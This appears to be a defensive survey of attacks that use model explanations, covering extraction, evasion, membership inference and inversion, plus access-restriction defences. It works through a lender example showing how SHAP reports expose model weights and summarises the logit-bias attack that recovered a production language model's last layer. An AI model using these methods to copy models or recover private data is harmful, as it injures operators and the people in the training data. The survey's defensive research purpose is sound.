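# Protecting machine-learning systems from attacks that use explanations: access restriction, encryption, delays and their limits

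## How explanations help an attacker

An explanation-guided attack on a machine-learning model uses an explanation of the model's output to succeed more often or with fewer attempts. The explanation might be a heat map over an image or a note on what would have turned a refused loan into an approved one. Operators release such explanations to help developers debug and to show customers what they could change. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of the security of explanation methods by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, names European data-protection law and the EU AI Act among the reasons explanations have spread. But the same explanations describe a system that its owner may want to keep secret.

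In the usual setting, the model runs as a service that takes an input (a query) from a customer or a customer's program and returns an output. The input is a list of numbers or categories called features, such as income, debt and working hours for a loan application, or pixel values for a photograph. The output may be just a label, such as "denied", or a score, such as a 0.35 probability of repayment. Someone who sees only these outputs has black-box access. Someone with white-box access also sees the model's internal workings and its parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Most operators give outsiders only black-box access and rely on this restriction for much of their security.

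### Explanation methods

An explanation method shows why a model gave an output. The most basic one for neural networks is the gradient, which lists how fast the output would rise or fall if each feature changed slightly. If the entry for income is 0.02 per thousand dollars, raising an applicant's income by a thousand dollars would raise the score by about 0.02. For images, developers usually overlay the gradient on the picture as a saliency map. Refinements include SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference input to the real one; and Grad-CAM, which marks whole regions of an image.

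LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need access to the model's internals. It varies one input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For an email marked as spam, LIME might give the word "winner" a weight of 0.4 and the word "meeting" a weight of −0.1.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between one output and the average output among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.60 and this one scores 0.35. SHAP might assign −0.20 to debt, −0.10 to a short job history and +0.05 to income, which add up to the difference of −0.25. Gradients, LIME and SHAP are all feature attributions, meaning that each gives every input feature a number for its influence on one output.

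A counterfactual explanation instead gives a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) includes an example from Adult, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The person is a 33-year-old professional with an associate degree who works 40 hours a week. In the counterfactual she has a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and a 39-hour week. The example is of little practical use to her, but it gives precise information about the model.

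Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) observe in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, that legitimate users and adversaries use explanations in much the same way but with opposite intent. This makes it hard to design an explanation that helps only legitimate users.

### What the attacker wants

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that a deployed model gives the wrong output, for instance by editing a malicious file until a detector no longer flags it. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses its outputs to build a copy, called a surrogate model. Researchers judge the surrogate by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it and the original agree.

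Other attacks target data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained on the records of one clinic's patients, confirming that a person's record was included reveals that they were a patient there. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs private data, such as a customer's income or a face, from what the service returns.

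In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds training examples that contain a hidden trigger, so that the trained model misclassifies any input with the trigger but otherwise behaves normally. Explanations can help with this attack too, because they show which features influence the model's decisions.

### The linear case

A black-box attacker has to find out which changes to the input affect the output. Without an explanation, the attacker can only do this by changing the input, querying the model again and comparing the outputs. A feature attribution provides some of this information directly.

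The saving is easiest to see in a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where x is a list of 100 feature values, w is a list of 100 weights, w·x is the sum of each value times its weight, and b is a constant. The attacker wants to find w and b, 101 unknown numbers in all. Each score gives one equation, so 101 suitable queries are enough. An input of all zeros returns b, and an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere returns that position's weight plus b. With fewer than 101 scores, many different models would fit the scores equally well.

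The gradient of this function is w for every input, so one gradient gives all 100 weights. One score then gives the constant, since b = f(x) − w·x. The attacker needs two answers instead of 101, or a single query if the service returns the score and explanation together. A limit of 50 queries a day would stretch the attack that uses only scores over three days but would not slow the one that uses gradients.

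In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) made this argument for a linear model without the constant, then extended it to neural networks. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit divides the input space along a flat surface, and the network is linear within each resulting region. The gradient is therefore constant within a region and changes across a surface by exactly the contribution of one unit. If the weight vectors of the h hidden units are linearly independent, the number of gradient queries needed to recover the network grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of input features, d. With outputs alone, it grows at least in proportion to h times d. This is plausible because the network has dh + h parameters, and a gradient provides d numbers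 while an output provides only one.

Milli and colleagues experimented with a hypothetical service that returned gradients along with its predictions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures for the same kind of network were 100 and 10,000. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made practically no difference. The attacker did not need realistic images either. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries brought the MNIST copy to 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries brought it to 71%.

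The advantage shrank on larger models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image networks, gradients cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy about tenfold. In those tests the copy had the same architecture as the target. When a ResNet-18 copy had to imitate a VGG11 target, gradients helped very little. The hundredfold saving therefore cannot be assumed for a large present-day system. Still, these first demonstrations showed that an attacker can use explanations to copy a model even when the service hides every parameter.

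### Evasion with a better sense of direction

To evade a model, an attacker needs to know only the direction in which to push one particular input, and a gradient gives that direction. In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet photo collection. When the service released raw gradients, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, their attacks needed only about a tenth of the queries to reach the same success rate as attacks without explanations.

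They attribute the gain to lower variance. A black-box attacker usually estimates the gradient by nudging the input in random directions and averaging the effects on the output. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 input numbers, so nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and most of what each query returns is noise. With n features and B random directions, the total variance of the estimate is (n + 1)‖∇f‖²/B, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the true gradient.

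An explanation lets the attacker weight the search towards a promising direction. Quan and colleagues use λ for how much the search relies on chance, from 1 (the explanation is not used) down to 0 (only the explanation is used), and show that the variance falls steadily to zero along with λ. Using the explanation also adds bias, equal to (1 − λ)²‖∇f‖²(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the explanation and the true gradient. An explanation close to the gradient therefore removes noise while adding almost no bias, but one that points elsewhere misdirects the attack. The algebra explains the direction of the effect better than its size. At λ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, the variance formula as printed gives a drop of only about a fifth, much less than one would expect to need for a tenfold saving.

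Even so, the measured effect is large. The table shows the success rates of targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong label, on a service that returned only its top label. In the last three columns, the service also returned an explanation.

| Queries | No explanation | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 23.8% |
| 4,000 | 5.1% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 57.6% |
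| 8,000 | 18.6% | 100% | 98.3% | 76.3% |

Small changes in what the service released considerably affected how much explanations helped the attacker. Many tools show only the absolute value of each gradient entry because the picture looks cleaner, but this hides whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. Hiding the sign cut the attacker's advantage to a factor of three to five when the attacker also saw scores, and to about two when the service returned only labels. In the same test, LIME gave the attack a limited improvement. Using Grad-CAM directly as the attack direction worked worse than using no explanation.

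The paper's other results are more mixed. Quan and colleagues base their membership inference attack on the observation that training makes a model more certain about the records it learns from, so those records have smaller gradients and less variation within their explanations. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 70% of the time, compared with 51% for an earlier attack of this type and 50% for guessing. For model extraction, using gradients saved 84% of the queries on CIFAR-10 but gave almost no benefit on a set of chest X-rays and a set of motion-sensor recordings. Most of the explanations for those two sets had very small values and contained little to copy.

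### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

A model's decision boundary separates the inputs it approves from those it refuses. An ordinary label shows which side of the boundary an input is on, but not how far away the boundary is. A counterfactual is a second input, chosen to be close to the first but on the other side. The boundary therefore lies between the two, and each query gives an attacker two labelled examples from the region where they are most useful for training a copy of the model.

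Counterfactuals help an attacker as much as gradients do when the classifier is linear. The shortest path from an input to a flat boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so the step to the exact nearest counterfactual (in straight-line distance) has the direction of w, and one such counterfactual is enough to determine the entire boundary. Real services return approximate counterfactuals and their models are rarely linear, so experiments are needed to show how much an attacker can learn in practice.

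Aïvodji and colleagues, who describe their work as the first study of extraction from counterfactuals, copied a small neural network trained for the Adult task. With 1,000 queries, the copy reached 94% fidelity when the attacker could draw inputs from the same population as the training data. Fidelity was about 93% when the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own, and 84 to 86% when inputs were drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. Knowing the network's architecture made no significant difference. Services that gave several different counterfactuals per query, which helps users, were easier to copy.

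For comparison, a copy trained only on labels, using 8,059 queries, reached 81%. That baseline looks weak. Its accuracy on the real task was 76%, about the share of people in the Adult dataset who earn $50,000 or less, so it may have learned little beyond giving the more common answer. A better-trained label-only copy would probably narrow the gap but would not change the geometry.

Besides saving subscription fees, a copy gives the attacker white-box access to a surrogate model, on which they can compute as many gradients as they need, in private and without querying the service. Inputs that fool the copy often fool the original too, because both have learned a similar boundary. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore describe extraction as a frequent first step towards other attacks. Quan and colleagues confirmed that the copy can be rough. They tuned a surrogate to match the target's explanations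 as well as its predictions, and it made evasion two to three times more efficient even with Grad-CAM, which had failed when they used it directly. Preparing an evasion attack may therefore leave few traces in the service's logs, or traces that look like ordinary customers asking for explanations.

### What work in 2025 and 2026 added

The early experiments left open whether attackers could do more than copy small models approximately. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of explanation-guided extraction, membership inference and inversion, with a cut-off in August 2026. It describes a move from approximate to exact extraction. Khouna and colleagues fully recovered decision trees and random forests (collections of such trees) from locally optimal counterfactuals, in many settings with far fewer queries than an established method for extracting trees. Otto and colleagues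 showed how to recover linear classifiers exactly from a few targeted queries. Both results assume that the service returns an optimal counterfactual, which many deployed tools do not guarantee.

The evidence now also covers graphs and brain-wave recordings. On NCI109, a benchmark of chemical compounds represented as graphs, an attack that used explanations produced a copy with fidelity 11.59 percentage points higher than an attack that used only predictions. On brain-wave recordings, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%, according to a preprint that Oksuz and colleagues treat with some caution.

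Model inversion is perhaps the least intuitive case, because the victim can be a customer whose data never went into training. Luo and colleagues reconstructed private inputs from the SHAP-style reports of commercial services, including those of Google and Microsoft. Toma and Kikuchi showed that the reconstruction has no error for linear regression with exact SHAP values. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, so anyone who knows the weight and the average can solve for the person's value.

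Oksuz and colleagues found no explanation method that is unsafe in every case. Some membership attacks that used counterfactuals performed close to random guessing, and pixel-level LIME and SHAP gave too little information to copy an image classifier. On their reading, risk rises when the released explanation preserves the quantity that an attack needs. It also depends on how the attacker gets the explanation, which can sometimes be derived from predictions alone.

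Their review does not cover evasion. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a doctoral dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (Sánchez Collado, 2026), partly addresses it for electricity networks. In realistic testbeds, explanations guided evasion and poisoning and made extraction easier. The targets included intrusion detectors and models that recognise power-quality faults. Attacks are harder here than on a photo benchmark because a manipulated signal must still obey the communication protocol and be physically plausible.

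### Three levels of defence

An operator can defend a system at three levels. System-level defences leave the model unchanged and control who may query it, what they receive and how fast, and what the operator encrypts or logs. Explanation-level defences alter the explanation before release, typically by adding noise. *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels*, an undated DAIS project summary from IBM and UCLA, proposes a defence of this kind based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one protected item. Model-level defences change the model or its training so that the model is harder to fool or to extract data from.

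There is a fair case that system-level defences are the most effective protection available now. An operator can add them to a model already in service without retraining it or making its explanations less accurate for honest users. Most of the attacks above also depend on something these defences control, either a supply of queries or access to someone's explanation report. But experiments with these attacks also show that attackers need fewer queries when explanations are better, which leaves fewer to restrict, and one may be enough against a linear model. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no defence is uniformly effective, and that each has to match the asset at risk and how the attacker obtains the explanation.

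## Working out how explanations reach an attacker and how much they add

A defence has to suit both the asset and the attacker's source of explanations. Before choosing a control, an operator therefore needs to identify the asset, the attacker's goal, what the attacker already knows, what the service returns and how many queries the attacker can send. Oksuz and colleagues compare attacks in roughly these terms and separately record how the explanation reached the attacker.

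An imaginary lender scores loan applications with a machine-learning model. It trained the model on the records of 40,000 past borrowers, each with 20 features such as income, debt and job history. Applicants use the service through a website. Brokers, who apply on behalf of many clients, connect their own software to the service, and each broker account may send 1,000 queries a month. The service returns a decision (approve or refuse) and an explanation that gives a SHAP value for each feature, but not the score behind the decision.

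The lender can't simply stop explaining its decisions. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) cites legal duties to give reasons for adverse credit decisions in the US and for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems in the EU. But these duties don't necessarily require the lender to release 20 exact numbers, so it still has some choice over what goes into the explanation.

Different attackers threaten different assets. A competitor may want to copy the model, and probably has loan records of its own to start from. A fraudster wants the model to wrongly approve an application, and may have nothing but that application. An investigator may want to know whether a certain person is among the past borrowers. Someone who gets hold of an applicant's explanation may want to work out the income and debts behind it. Even information that the lender keeps out of the model can leak.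 Duddu and Boutet, in a study covered in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations after removing those attributes from the data. They could do this because other features served as proxies. The explanations gave them better guesses than the predictions did.

### Why "black-box" is too coarse a label

Oksuz and colleagues separate what the attacker knows about the model from what the interface discloses, because the label "black-box" does not distinguish the two. Most security assessments would call the lender's service black-box, since nobody outside sees its parameters. They would use the same label whether a service returned only "approve" or "refuse" or included the full gradient with every answer, even though a single gradient from a linear model reveals all its weights.

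Their review describes MEGEX, an attack by Miura and colleagues. The attacker has no data and trains a second network to generate queries, which requires the target's gradients. MEGEX takes these from the explanations instead of estimating them from predictions, and Miura and colleagues proved that its training step is then equivalent to that of an attacker with white-box access. On CIFAR-10, their copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for an attack that used predictions. Both query counts far exceed what the lender allows, but the attack worked even though the service hid its parameters throughout. "White-box" would also be the wrong label for it, because the attacker never saw those parameters.

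The lender's own interface can also reveal information about an applicant's hidden score, though less obviously. If the lender computes its SHAP values from that score, anyone who adds up the 20 values learns how far the score is from the average. Assessors would miss this if they recorded the interface only as "black-box, decision only".

### Five acquisition paths

Oksuz and colleagues identify five acquisition paths, or ways an explanation reaches an attacker. The most familiar is release by the service itself. For example, a dishonest broker might submit made-up applications, collect the decisions and SHAP values, and train a copy of the model on them. Most published attacks work this way. The natural place to control this path is the part of the service that returns explanations, by limiting who may call it, how often, and how much detail it gives.

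An attacker can also derive explanations that the service does not provide. If the lender switched its explanations off, the broker could still train a surrogate model on the decisions and compute SHAP values on the surrogate. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied the reconstruction of private images. Oksuz and colleagues report that explanations from a surrogate improved the reconstructions even when the target released none. To control this path, the lender has to consider its predictions, because the surrogate is trained on them.

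Deriving an explanation can be slow. LIME tests 5,000 variations of an input by default, so a broker with 1,000 queries a month would need five months to run it once against the lender's model. A surrogate needs fewer queries per explanation because the attacker can reuse the lender's answers for every later explanation.

Attackers can also get explanations from other people's reports. Suppose a refused applicant forwards the lender's explanation to a debt adviser, and a thief copies it from the adviser's mailbox. In their attack on commercial services, Luo and colleagues first sent their own queries to learn how features relate to SHAP values, then applied that relationship to someone else's report. The person who made the query, the person whose data it contained and the attacker may be different people, so an assessment should name all three. Limiting the thief's queries can slow the learning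 stage, but it can't protect a report that the applicant requested legitimately. The lender has to protect the report itself through rules on storage, access, sharing and deletion.

Employees, contractors and auditors may obtain explanations through privileged access. For example, self-influence measures how much a training record affected the model's output for that same record. Cohen and Giryes used it for membership inference, but computing it requires access to the model and to information from its training. An outside broker could not compute it, but a contractor who debugs the lender's model perhaps could. The lender can control this access through internal permissions, including those for files left over from training and debugging.

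Last, the lender might publish an explanation of its whole model, such as a small decision tree that approximates it, to show the public how it makes decisions. Naretto and colleagues found that such a tree can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does. The tree leaked more when it imitated the model more closely and when the model had overfitted more, meaning that it had learned its training records too specifically. Once the tree is published, anyone can query it without limit on their own computer, so the lender has to test it for leaks beforehand.

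### Marginal leakage

Knowing that an explanation can reach an attacker doesn't tell the lender how much difference it makes. The attacker might have succeeded with the decisions alone. Oksuz and colleagues define the contribution of the explanation, or marginal leakage, as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of attack A, and the vertical bar means "given". The attacker has the prediction output o, auxiliary knowledge K (such as records similar to the training data) and a budget of Q queries. The explanation e appears only in the first term, so Δ is the attacker's success with the explanation minus its success without it. If M is an error, which the attacker wants to keep small, the order of subtraction is reversed.

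The lender can measure Δ by attacking a test copy of its own service. It knows which records it used for training, so it can check every guess. It runs each attack once with explanations and once without, keeping the model, the attacker's starting records and the query budget the same. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Attack and measure of success | Without explanation | With explanation | Δ |
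|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: fidelity after 1,000 queries | 84% | 93% | 9 points |
| Membership inference: past borrowers identified at a 1% false-positive rate | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Inversion: average error in an applicant's income | $14,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |

The left-hand column matters as much as Δ. If the lender withdrew its explanations, a competitor could still build a copy with 84% fidelity. How serious a threat this is depends on the share of applicants the model approves. If it approves 80%, a copy that approves everybody already has 80% fidelity. The lender could also measure how many queries the explanations save an attacker. If the attack needed 4,000 queries to reach 93% fidelity without explanations, the explanations would have cut the work on one broker account from four months to one.

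Suppose the lender tests membership inference on 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 from outside it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker wrongly identifies ten outsiders as past borrowers. It correctly identifies 20 past borrowers without explanations and 60 with them. Yet overall accuracy at this setting rises only from 50.5% to 52.5%, because the attack still misses most borrowers. This is why Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to report success at a low false-positive rate alongside averages. The test also has to be large enough, since a rate of 0.1% would allow only one wrong identification among these 1,000 outsiders, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

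Some attacks can't run without explanations, such as one that measures the distance from an applicant to a counterfactual. The lender should compare such an attack with the best prediction-only attack that has the same knowledge and budget. This slightly changes the meaning of Δ, from the effect of explanations on one attack to their effect on a capable attacker who can choose between attacks. For a fixed attack, Δ can be negative, as when Quan and colleagues used Grad-CAM directly and did worse than with no explanation, but a capable attacker would ignore an unhelpful explanation.

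The lender also has to decide what counts as a query. A request for a LIME explanation makes the service run its model about 5,000 times, compared with once for a decision, but a limit on requests counts each as one. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting outside requests and, where possible, how many times the model runs for each.

### How much explanations added in experiments

Few experiments have cleanly compared copies trained on predictions alone with copies trained on predictions plus explanations. Oksuz and colleagues single out one by Yan and colleagues, which tested both kinds of copy on image classifiers within a single design. Explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures. The gains reached 9.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. The gains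 were plausibly smaller on the first two datasets because those are easier, and predictions alone already suffice for a good copy.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, tested extraction on simpler models and tabular data. Their attack uses LIME or SHAP explanations to choose its next queries. It starts from a few realistic records and changes the values of the features that the explanation ranks highest (three in most tests). LIME's explanations also list thresholds for each feature, so the attacker can move a value just past a threshold. The attacker then queries the model with the altered records and trains a copy on the answers.

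On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the copy of a decision tree matched the original on every test case after 10 queries. Earlier attacks that aimed at exact copies had needed 246. On Adult, the copy of a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, reached 99.8% fidelity after 1,000 queries, while the earlier attacks had needed 1,485.

These results show that the attack works, but they don't measure Δ. The baseline was a copy trained on the starting records with no queries at all, so comparing the attack with it can't separate the value of the explanations from the value of the answers. The query counts for rival attacks came from other papers, which made different assumptions about what the attacker sees. For a breast-cancer dataset, *AUTOLYCUS* claimed a 6.4-fold reduction in queries, based on a guess at how many a rival attack would need. In their 2026 review, the same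 three researchers say that no such ratio can be established.

The attack failed on images. A single pixel means little, and the LIME and SHAP weights for individual pixels were about equal in strength, so an attacker couldn't use them to choose what to change. In several tests on tables, SHAP was less useful than LIME because it ranks features without showing where a decision changes. On Mushroom, a table of mushroom characteristics, the SHAP version of the attack hardly improved on the no-query baseline except on logistic regression models. This is mildly reassuring for the lender, whose service returns SHAP values, but a different attack could exploit the fact that these values add up to the score.

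*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a membership inference attack that uses an explanation to find the most and least relevant regions of an image. The attack changes these regions step by step and records how the model's confidence falls. This helps identify training images because models tend to react differently to them. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack had an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 with seven explanation methods on CIFAR-100. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training image above a random outside image, and guessing gives 0.5.

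Liu and colleagues then ran an ablation, a test that removes one component to see its effect. They divided and altered the images without using any explanation, and the attack still performed substantially better than older ones. Part of the gain therefore came from querying many altered versions of each image. The similar results for seven rather different explanation methods also suggest this. According to *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024), the attack needs a shadow model (a stand-in that the attacker trains to mimic the target) and the target's losses, as well as the complete feature attributions.

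Hamdache and colleagues need much less. Their attack uses the fact that training often pushes the decision boundary away from the records a model learned from. If LIME's linear model for an input x has weights w and a constant b, the distance from x to that model's boundary is

d = |w·x + b − 0.5| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The attacker sets a threshold for d using about 30 records whose membership is known, and then needs one query per person. On three standard datasets, the attack was right 85%, 71% and 64% of the time. A simpler attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly, scored 69%, 66% and 65% on the same models. The differences are roughly 16, 5 and −1 points. They are only approximate values of Δ, because the simpler attack did not use the 30 known records.

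The advantage also depends on the query budget. Hamdache and colleagues cite published figures of 87%, 89% and 80% on the same three datasets for an earlier attack that saw only labels, but that attack used about 10,000 queries per person. Under the lender's limit, it would take ten months per person. Explanations can make a large difference when an attacker has one query per person but may make none when the attacker has 10,000. The lender should therefore measure Δ at the query budget an attacker could realistically obtain, including through several accounts.

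For counterfactuals, the attack's success depended on the method used to generate them. On Texas-100, a set of hospital records, the attack was right 82% of the time with one method and 63% with another. The more revealing method found a counterfactual for 96% of outside records but only 78% of training records, so a reply of "no explanation available" was evidence that a record had been used in training. On Adult, the attack was right only 49% to 51% of the time with all three counterfactual methods, no better than guessing. Hamdache and colleagues attribute the low leakage on Adult to its small number of features and to a model that performed about equally well on training records and new ones. The lender's model has only 20 features and could be similar, but the lender would have to test this.

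A low Δ applies only to the attacks the lender tried. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, describes LIME and other methods that vary the input as comparatively resilient to membership inference. An earlier attack based on the variance of LIME's weights had done no better than guessing. But Hamdache and colleagues then computed a distance from the same kind of explanation and reached 85% on one of the same datasets.

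The 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues review deal mostly with images and tables. None of them attacks a text model, and only one covers graphs. The attacker's gains in that study varied with the model's architecture and the explanation method. Hamdache and colleagues also leave text and large language models to future work. An operator of a text model therefore has no published Δ in this literature to use, and would have to measure it on the service itself.

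## Restricting access to models and explanations

An operator that knows how much its explanations help an attacker can show them to fewer people and make them less detailed. The lender has to decide who gets the model's parameters, which roles see explanations, how much detail each role needs, and when to withdraw access.

### Parameters, roles and levels of detail

A model's parameters should stay private, because anyone who has them can run every explanation method offline, without limit. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes two suitable measures. Under structured access, outsiders reach the model only through a central point, where the operator can monitor use and block individual users. Under role-based access control, an employee's job determines which files they can open.

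Their catalogue covers general-purpose AI systems, and some of its measures suit only very large models. One is to limit a data centre's outgoing bandwidth, so that copying the parameters would take long enough for somebody to notice. This would not help the lender, because a linear model with 20 features has only 21 parameters, and even a sizeable collection of decision trees can fit in an email attachment.

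Explanations need their own permission, separate from the one for decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues treat the two as separate interfaces in their definition of extraction, and a real service can separate them too. The brokers' software may need a decision within seconds, but it can work without 20 SHAP values. The lender could divide access like this:

| Role | What the lender provides | What could still go wrong |
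|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A written reason for their own refusal, naming the main factors | The applicant learns which figures to falsify next time |
| Broker | Decisions, plus written reasons for real clients | The broker trains a copy on the decisions |
| Credit analyst | The top few features with rounded values, for assigned cases | The analyst passes on applicants' financial details |
| Developer | Parameters and full SHAP values, with test records where possible | The developer copies the model |
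| Auditor | Parameters and full SHAP values during the audit, on the lender's machines | The auditor leaks what they learn |

How much an explanation reveals depends heavily on its level of detail. If the lender's model is linear and its features are independent, each SHAP value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), the weight wᵢ times the gap between the applicant's value xᵢ and the average mᵢ. A dishonest broker can submit two applications that differ in every feature and subtract one report's SHAP values from the other's. The averages cancel, leaving wᵢ = (φᵢ − φᵢ′)/(xᵢ − xᵢ′), so two reports are enough to calculate all 20 weights.

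Showing only the top four features, with exact values, would barely slow this broker down. The broker could give four features extreme values and leave the other 16 near the average, which would usually put those four at the top of the list. Two such applications reveal four weights, so ten reveal all 20. Rounding the displayed values makes each estimate less precise, but the broker can offset much of this by choosing inputs that are far apart.

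A written reason that names factors without giving numbers rules out this calculation. It also seems to give attackers little help with at least one other kind of extraction. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the *AUTOLYCUS* attack and found that, across six datasets and five types of model, following LIME's or SHAP's ranking of features gave no systematic advantage over changing features at random. Their result covers default settings on tabular data and does not address fraud. A fraudster with a single application would gain something from learning that debt counted most against it.

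The last option is to give no explanation. The lender could withhold explanations for hypothetical applications, which brokers submit to see what a client might be offered. Honest brokers would probably miss these explanations, but a dishonest broker would have to tie each request for an explanation to a real person.

If the lender discovers misuse, it can revoke an account to stop further queries through it, but it can't recall the reports a broker has saved or delete a copy of the model the broker has trained. In the linear example, two reports would already have been enough. Revocation works better against attacks that need many queries, if the broker can't return through another account. Revocation also matters inside the company, where people often keep permissions after they change jobs.

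Tiered access has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Oksuz and colleagues compare defences and list access control for explanation reports as a proposal from earlier reviews, whereas they cite experiments for several kinds of noise. The argument for tiered access rests mostly on reasoning about which ways of obtaining explanations it blocks. It clearly blocks some, since a broker can't save a SHAP value that the service never sent, but nobody in this literature has measured how much an attacker's success falls when a real organisation restricts access by role.

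### How language-model providers restricted token probabilities

Providers of language models have already restricted an output because researchers used it to extract part of a model. Before a language model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. In early 2024, OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and add a bias to the logits of tokens they selected, for example to keep a chatbot from using certain words.

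In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined these two functions to recover a model's last layer. This layer multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a matrix with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In Meta's openly released LLaMA models, l was 32,000 and h was between 4,096 and 8,192. Because h is smaller than l, the 32,000 logits contain at most h independent numbers.

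An attacker can use this to measure h. They collect the full list of logits for one random prompt after another. The first h lists are independent, but every later list is a combination of those, so the number of independent lists stops growing at h. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, it stopped at 2,048, the correct value. The same lists also give the matrix itself, up to an unknown linear transformation.

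The services did not return full lists of logits, only the logarithms of the top five probabilities. The bias made up for this. Adding a large bias B to four tokens lifts them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token R. All five log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, so subtracting one from another removes it. If y is a log-probability from the service and z is a logit without the bias, then

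z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

for each of the four tokens i. Every query therefore gives four logits relative to the reference, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

Extracting the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost $4 and $12. OpenAI confirmed that the values of h were correct. Carlini and colleagues spent $200 to find h for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000, but they did not extract it. They saw no obvious way to extract the other layers and no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. The attack mattered because it showed that customers could extract exact parameters from a commercial language model.

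After receiving the findings, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues discuss removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing requests that use the bias and the probabilities together. Each change would limit what honest customers can do, since some of them use the bias to control the form of a model's answers.

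Hiding only the probabilities would not have stopped attackers from recovering logits. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best attack of this type needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the service returned probabilities. Hiding the probabilities is therefore a useful deterrent, but it falls well short of preventing the attack.

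Language-model services still differed in 2026 in how many token probabilities they returned. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists none for OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, the top five for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and the top 20 for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. These restrictions may not all be responses to the 2024 attack, since providers may withhold probabilities for other reasons. But they show that a large provider can run a popular service without returning token probabilities.

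Some providers also restrict reasoning traces, the intermediate text that certain models write before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw traces and showed users summaries instead. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which announced the model, gives competitive advantage as one of the reasons. Anthropic's documentation for its 2025 Claude 4 models also describes showing summaries instead of full traces, to prevent misuse. By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with both the traces and the parameters open.

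A reasoning trace can be a poor explanation of how a model works. Gipiškis and colleagues note that the reasoning is sometimes inconsistent with the model's final answer. A competitor can still train a copy on the trace, because it can be useful for training even if it is inaccurate. Providing only a summary gives the competitor less to train on, but the answers are still available. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that copied language models from their answers alone. In an early one, Krishna and colleagues made competitive copies of services built on BERT, a Google language model, using only the ability to send queries.

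### Why attackers can do without the restricted output

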